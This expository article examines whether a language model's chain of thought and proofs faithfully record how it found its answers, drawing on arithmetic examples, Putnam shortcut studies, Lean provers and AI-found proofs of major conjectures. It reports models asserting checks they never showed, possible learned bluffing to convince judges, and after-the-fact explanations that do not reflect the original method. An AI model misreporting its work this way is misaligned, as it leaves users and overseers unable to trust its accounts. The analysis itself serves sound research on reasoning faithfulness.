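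Direct-answer accuracy roughly shows where the limit lies for a given model. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of Greenblatt's competition problems directly and 91 percent after reasoning. If the 91 percent includes nearly all the problems it solved directly, then about half of its correct answers after reasoning were to problems it could solve without written reasoning. The argument doesn't guarantee that those answers came from the written steps, but it is much stronger for the other half.

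Without written steps, accuracy falls gradually with each added operation instead of dropping suddenly at some length. As models improve, they can also evaluate harder expressions without writing. A nested expression that GPT-4 could almost never evaluate this way may need no written steps in a newer model, so the same chain of thought can be necessary for one model and optional for the other.

A model may use written steps even when it does not need them. Some models could probably have done the short sums in the study by Kudo and colleagues without written steps, yet the answers followed those steps closely. When a model can solve a problem without writing out the steps, a reader has to test whether the answer depends on them, because their presence alone does not show this.

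### Reading a line that skips a calculation

Suppose a theatre sells 47 seats at $12 and 35 seats at $8, and its costs are $260. Asked how much is left, a model writes: "Ticket sales come to $844, so $844 − $260 = $584 is left." Both numbers are right, but the model has not shown how it got 844. It could have found it in at least three ways:

| Route | Values on the way |
|---|---|
| Multiply each group and add | 564 and 280 |
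| Charge $8 for all 82 seats, then add $4 for each of the 47 | 656 and 188 |
| Estimate the size and find the last digit separately | about 840, ending in 4 |

A reader can check that 844 is correct and infer that the model had some way of arriving at it by the time it wrote the number, but not that the model computed 564 and 280 internally. Although the most obvious method produces those intermediate values, the written line would look the same whichever method the model used.

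The skip itself is not suspicious, because it covers two multiplications and an addition. A model that gets each operation right 88 percent of the time, roughly Opus 4.5's rate on random expressions, would get all three right about 68 percent of the time. The text already written may raise that rate, since repeating a question or adding filler improves Opus 4.5's direct answers. No direct-answer result comes close to a correct product of two 20-digit numbers, so one given without working would suggest a calculator, a remembered result or reasoning that the company doesn't display.

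The next step, from 844 to 584, is easier to judge. Someone who can edit the text and have the model continue from there could change 844 to 854. If the model then gives 594, it is using the written number. If it still gives 584, it is getting the answer from somewhere else, perhaps from the question.

A model's own mistakes can provide similar evidence without any editing. If the model wrongly writes that sales come to $834 and then that $574 is left, it has probably used the wrong total. If it instead gives the correct $584, the final answer probably didn't come from the written total. A single case like this could be two errors that happened to cancel out, but a model that often recovers from its written mistakes without mentioning them is not relying on what it writes.

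If asked afterwards how it got 844, the model would probably write that 47 × 12 is 564 and 35 × 8 is 280, because most people would explain it that way. This explanation would be a new calculation, made with 844 already in the context, so it wouldn't identify the method the model originally used.

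## Can a model's proof be read as a record of how it was found?

A correct proof shows why a theorem is true, but it usually reveals little about how anyone found it. For example, "3,599 = 59 × 61" is a complete proof that 3,599 is not prime, and a reader can check it with one multiplication. The author may have noticed that 3,599 is 60² − 1, tried one prime after another, or remembered the factors, and the text of the proof would be the same in each case.

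Human mathematicians also leave their search out of their proofs, along with much of the argument. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, note that even very rigorous proofs in ordinary prose omit large amounts of logical detail. Readers accept this because they assume the author did the missing work, and they know roughly how much a person can do without paper. Readers who doubt a step can also ask the author for notes.

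None of this carries over easily to a model. It may have done a missing calculation in reasoning hidden from the user, in a separate program, within its forward passes, or not at all. If asked for the details, it writes a new explanation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for 36 + 59. It was also trained on many proofs in which "a routine calculation shows" stood for work a person had done, and it can write the phrase without doing the work.

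Training may make this worse. Lemmata's *The Inferences We Make Along the Way* points out that a prose proof is only a sketch, so a missing detail isn't necessarily a flaw, and a model rewarded for convincing a judge could learn to bluff. When people do this, mathematicians jokingly call it proof by intimidation.

### Unjustified leaps in prose proofs

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such leaps in answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. They tested six models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba on 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess. Three of the six models wrote long reasoning before replying.

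The researchers kept only the replies with a correct final answer, since a bad step in a wrong solution is probably a mistake. A model then picked out the steps the written argument depended on, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one. They read every reply this process flagged. A step counted as a shortcut if it was clearly illogical and the model never said so in its reply.

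One problem is to find the positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works. For n = 2, it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which make the left side 14, and found no suitable c. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2, but the reply contains no such examination.

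Shortcuts like this appeared in 18.8 percent of correct replies. The rate was about 17 percentage points lower in the models that reasoned at length. Arcuschin and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current rates may be quite different.

To test whether the models could recognise the bad steps, they also showed each model its own reply in a separate conversation and asked about the step. The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified the same steps as clearly illogical. These models could therefore recognise the flaw when asked to look for one, but the result doesn't show that they had noticed it while writing.

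Shortcuts also appeared on the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training data ended, so memorised solutions can't explain all of them. When the researchers generated new replies to problems that had produced a shortcut, 65 percent contained one again. Some problems therefore seem more likely than others to produce shortcuts, which random slips would not explain.

### Error, omitted step or hidden calculation?

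The leap in the Putnam example is an error in the proof, even though the conclusion is true. No amount of hidden arithmetic could justify it, because there are infinitely many cases. It needs an argument. If n is at least 3, then 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ − 2aⁿ is even, so b is even. It follows that a and then c are even too, and halving all three gives a smaller solution. Repeating this would give ever smaller positive integers, which is impossible. (A similar argument with multiples of 3 deals with n = 2.)

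This argument is short enough that a model might represent some version of it internally, but the reply is no evidence that it did. The model could also have guessed from the one case it tried that larger values of n would fail.

A missing calculation is easier to assess, because a reader can redo it and check the result. If the result is right, the proof may be good, but the text still doesn't show where the number came from, as with the $844 in ticket sales. The model may have written the calculation out earlier and left it out of the final version, as a person would, or it may have produced the number without ever writing the steps.

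### When the checker does the arithmetic

In a computer-checked proof, the missing arithmetic may have taken place in the checker instead of the model. Lean, the most widely used system for such proofs in AI research, is a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The author proves a statement by writing commands called tactics, and Lean works out the details of each one. These are four common ones:

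| Command | What Lean does | Example of what it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| norm_num | Evaluates expressions made of numbers | (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49 |
| ring | Expands and rearranges both sides of an equation and compares them | (x + 3)(2x − 5) = 2x² + x − 15 |
| simp | Rewrites a statement again and again using known equations | x + 0 = x |
| nlinarith | Searches for a way to combine known inequalities, including their products | a² + b² ≥ 2ab |

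To prove the first example, a model needs to write only "norm_num", and Lean then computes 21 and 42. The model doesn't need to find the 49, because it is already in the statement the model is proving. But when a model introduces its own claim partway through a proof, it must come up with the right numbers before Lean can check them.

A problem from the 1984 AIME shows how much one command can do. The numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on increase by 1 each time, and the first 98 add up to 137. The task is to find a₂ + a₄ + … + a₉₈. A person would notice that each of these 49 terms is one more than the term before it, so their sum is 49 more than the sum of the other terms. Since the two sums total 137, they are 93 and 44, and the answer is 93.

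In 2022, an OpenAI model similar to GPT-3 produced a formal proof that was shorter than the one a person had written. Expanded Universe's *comparing formal proofs of aime_1984_p1* traced what happened when Lean ran the model's proof. One simp command expanded the two sums into lists of 98 and 49 terms. Another replaced a₉₈ with a₉₇ + 1, then with a₉₆ + 2, and so on down to a₀ + 98, and did the same for every other term. After a few hundred rewrites of each kind, the condition was 98a₀ + 4,851 = 137 and the required sum was 49a₀ + 2,450, which left only simple algebra.

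The model therefore didn't use the clever observation and, as far as anyone can tell, did no hidden arithmetic. It didn't even have to find the 93, which was in the statement. The proof's shortness is not evidence of insight or of a long calculation inside the model. The proof also contained unnecessary commands, since the blog's author found a version that used the same method with less than half as many.

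### Provers with and without written reasoning

Some models can write formal proofs either directly or after reasoning in words. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained models of two sizes to do both. These are the percentages of problems solved on miniF2F, a set of 244 formal problems drawn largely from school competitions, along with the average length of the output:

| Model and mode | One attempt | 32 attempts | 8,192 attempts | Tokens per attempt |
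|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, direct | 55.5 | 68.0 | 75.0 | 443 |
| 7 billion, with reasoning | 58.6 | 75.6 | 82.0 | 4,489 |
| 671 billion, direct | 59.5 | 73.8 | 78.3 | 762 |
| 671 billion, with reasoning | 61.9 | 82.4 | 88.9 | 6,752 |

Written reasoning made little difference on a single attempt, and for the larger model the gap was within the margin of error. It mattered more over many attempts and on harder problems. With 1,024 attempts at each Putnam problem, the larger model solved 16 problems without written reasoning and 49 with it.

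Even in the direct mode, a model doesn't have to do the whole proof internally. A proof of 762 tokens takes 762 forward passes, and most of its lines are intermediate claims that later lines can use. Lean also does much of the algebra. The scores show that these models often don't need a plan in words, but they don't show that the models reason without written steps.

The larger model often wrote short comments in words even in direct mode, although the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. Ren and colleagues suggest that large models may do some reasoning internally and express part of it in these comments. But Lean ignores comments, and models' training code contains many of them, so the model may be imitating that code. The text of one proof, about the cosines of π/7, 2π/7 and 3π/7, is hardly a reliable account of a plan, because the comment "Use the polynomial equation to find the sum of cosines"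 appears four times and several other lines prove only that a quantity equals itself.

The same proof does contain a promising candidate for algebra done without writing out the steps. With c for the cosine of π/7, the task is to show that c − cos(2π/7) + cos(3π/7) = 1/2. The model writes the standard formulas 2c² − 1 and 4c³ − 3c for the other two cosines, and later claims that 8c³ − 4c² − 4c + 1 = 0. Getting this from the formulas requires substituting them into the original equation, collecting the terms and multiplying by 2, but the model writes none of those steps. In Lean, a claim also comes before its proof, so the model had to produce the coefficients 8, −4, −4 and 1 before it wrote anything to justify them. It may have worked them out internally, or it may have remembered them, because this is a well-known equation for the cosine of π/7.

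Even when these models reason in words first, the proof may not follow that reasoning. Ren and colleagues noticed during training that the structure of the proofs often differed from the plan, so they added a reward for including every step of the plan. Some of the agreement between plan and proof therefore comes from that reward.

A plan can also contain mistakes that never reach the checker. In one example, a model has to rule out a case where 3qr − 6q − 6r + 7 = 0. It rewrites this as (3q − 6)(4r − 8) = −47, but the right-hand side should be 20. The conclusion still holds because the left-hand side is at least 72 for the allowed values of q and r. Lean checks only the code, so a correct formal proof would not reveal the arithmetic error in the plan.

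One finished proof can also combine the work of several models. *Hilbert* (2025) had a general model break a problem into parts and passed them to the smaller DeepSeek prover in direct mode. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model, the system solved 98.4 percent of miniF2F, while the prover alone solved 61.3 percent in four attempts. Because the system joined the pieces into one proof, a reader can't tell from the prover's direct mode how much reasoning in words went into the whole.

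A formal proof may also depend more on remembered theorem names than on logic. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested this with 68 problems about whole numbers, replacing the names of definitions and theorems with random strings and ruling out powerful commands such as simp. Accuracy fell significantly for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so the last three didn't depend mainly on familiar names. Li adds that no model wrote about recognising ordinary arithmetic behind the random names, but a model could recognise it without writing so.

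### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The counterexample is easy to check, but its text gives almost no clue to how it was found. The conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn n numbers into n numbers. Each such map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near a point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points can have the same result.

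The counterexample turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), the three polynomials equal −1/4, 0 and 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first polynomial is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Two different points have the same result, so the map has no inverse. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives this result.

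The remaining step is to check that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes more algebra but no new ideas. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the example in Isabelle, another proof assistant, on the day they learned of it (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*).

Finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that a brute-force search was very unlikely to have found it. According to the corrected numbers in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a general map of this degree has 360 coefficients, which would have to satisfy 1,329 equations for the determinant to be constant.

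Several people have since worked out how one could arrive at the example. Tao started from the fact that a typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors. It can therefore be split into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, which is why three points have the same result. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits David Speyer with a geometric explanation based on the tangent lines of a curve, published four days after the counterexample. van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, wrote that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the counterexample, and showed a way to find it with elementary mathematics and no AI.

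These reconstructions explain the example, but the model may have taken any of these routes or none of them. Other attempts to recover its route have the same problem. *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* gives a prompt to make Fable find the map again, with hints such as looking for a map in which three points share each result. The resulting reasoning comes from a new run that had help from the known answer. j2kun, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, passed on a suggestion that the idea came from an older example by the mathematician Vitushkin, but that suggestion came from a later conversation with Claude.

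### What did models do when they confirmed it?

Many people gave the map to other models, some of which replied that they had verified it. In one test of 14 models without web search, seven confirmed the counterexample and five rejected it on the mistaken grounds that the determinant wasn't constant. Gemini 3.5 Flash replied that it had checked the claims numerically and symbolically.

Such a reply is not evidence of implicit evaluation. At least some models wrote out reasoning before they answered. In other cases, a model with software access provided by users did the algebra with SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. The prompt in the 14-model test also contained the determinant, the three points and their common result, so a model could agree without calculating anything.

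A reader could also mistake a partial check for a full one. When x and y are both 0, most of the terms vanish and it is easy to see that the determinant is −2. A model that checked only this case and wrote that the determinant was −2 would be right about the map but would have verified almost none of the claim. This is the same kind of leap as in the Putnam example.

A better test would be to ask a model for the value of one polynomial at one point, without giving it the results or allowing written working. Researchers could also change the 13/2 in the second point to 11/2, which changes the results to −1/8, −3/4 and 1. A model that still confirms the claim has not checked it. If the model gives the new values, only patching values such as −13/16 and 9/16 could show whether it calculated them or found them some other way.

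### Millions of lines without a history

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is an extreme case of a proof that people could verify before they understood it. Alpöge found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper.

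The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct a day later. It confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly this statement, and that several independent programs accept the proof. All four checks test correctness, so they would have had the same outcome if a person had written the code or if the model had found the argument in a different way.

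Extracting even the argument from the code takes work. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran independent checks and began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The guide's second version had 265 pages and still relied on the Lean code for the main inequality. Readers of a finished guide would see why the hypothesis is true, but they would need the model's working to learn how it found the proof.

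Anthropic has published some working of this kind for a different project. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents spent eleven days turning the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning, with mistakes and abandoned routes that the finished proof doesn't need. On the third day, for example, one agent pointed out that another had wrongly assumed a limit on the denominators of certain coefficients. The second agent agreed and dropped its planned method, but noted that the statement might still be true.

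These excerpts are a much better source than the proof for how it was found, but they are a selection made mostly by Claude, and they have the limits of any written reasoning. On the sixth day, after a human reviewer's remark, Claude had to reread the finished statements to work out which of two arguments by the mathematician Barry Mazur its proof had followed. It concluded that the proof used the 1977 argument, not the better-known one from 1978.
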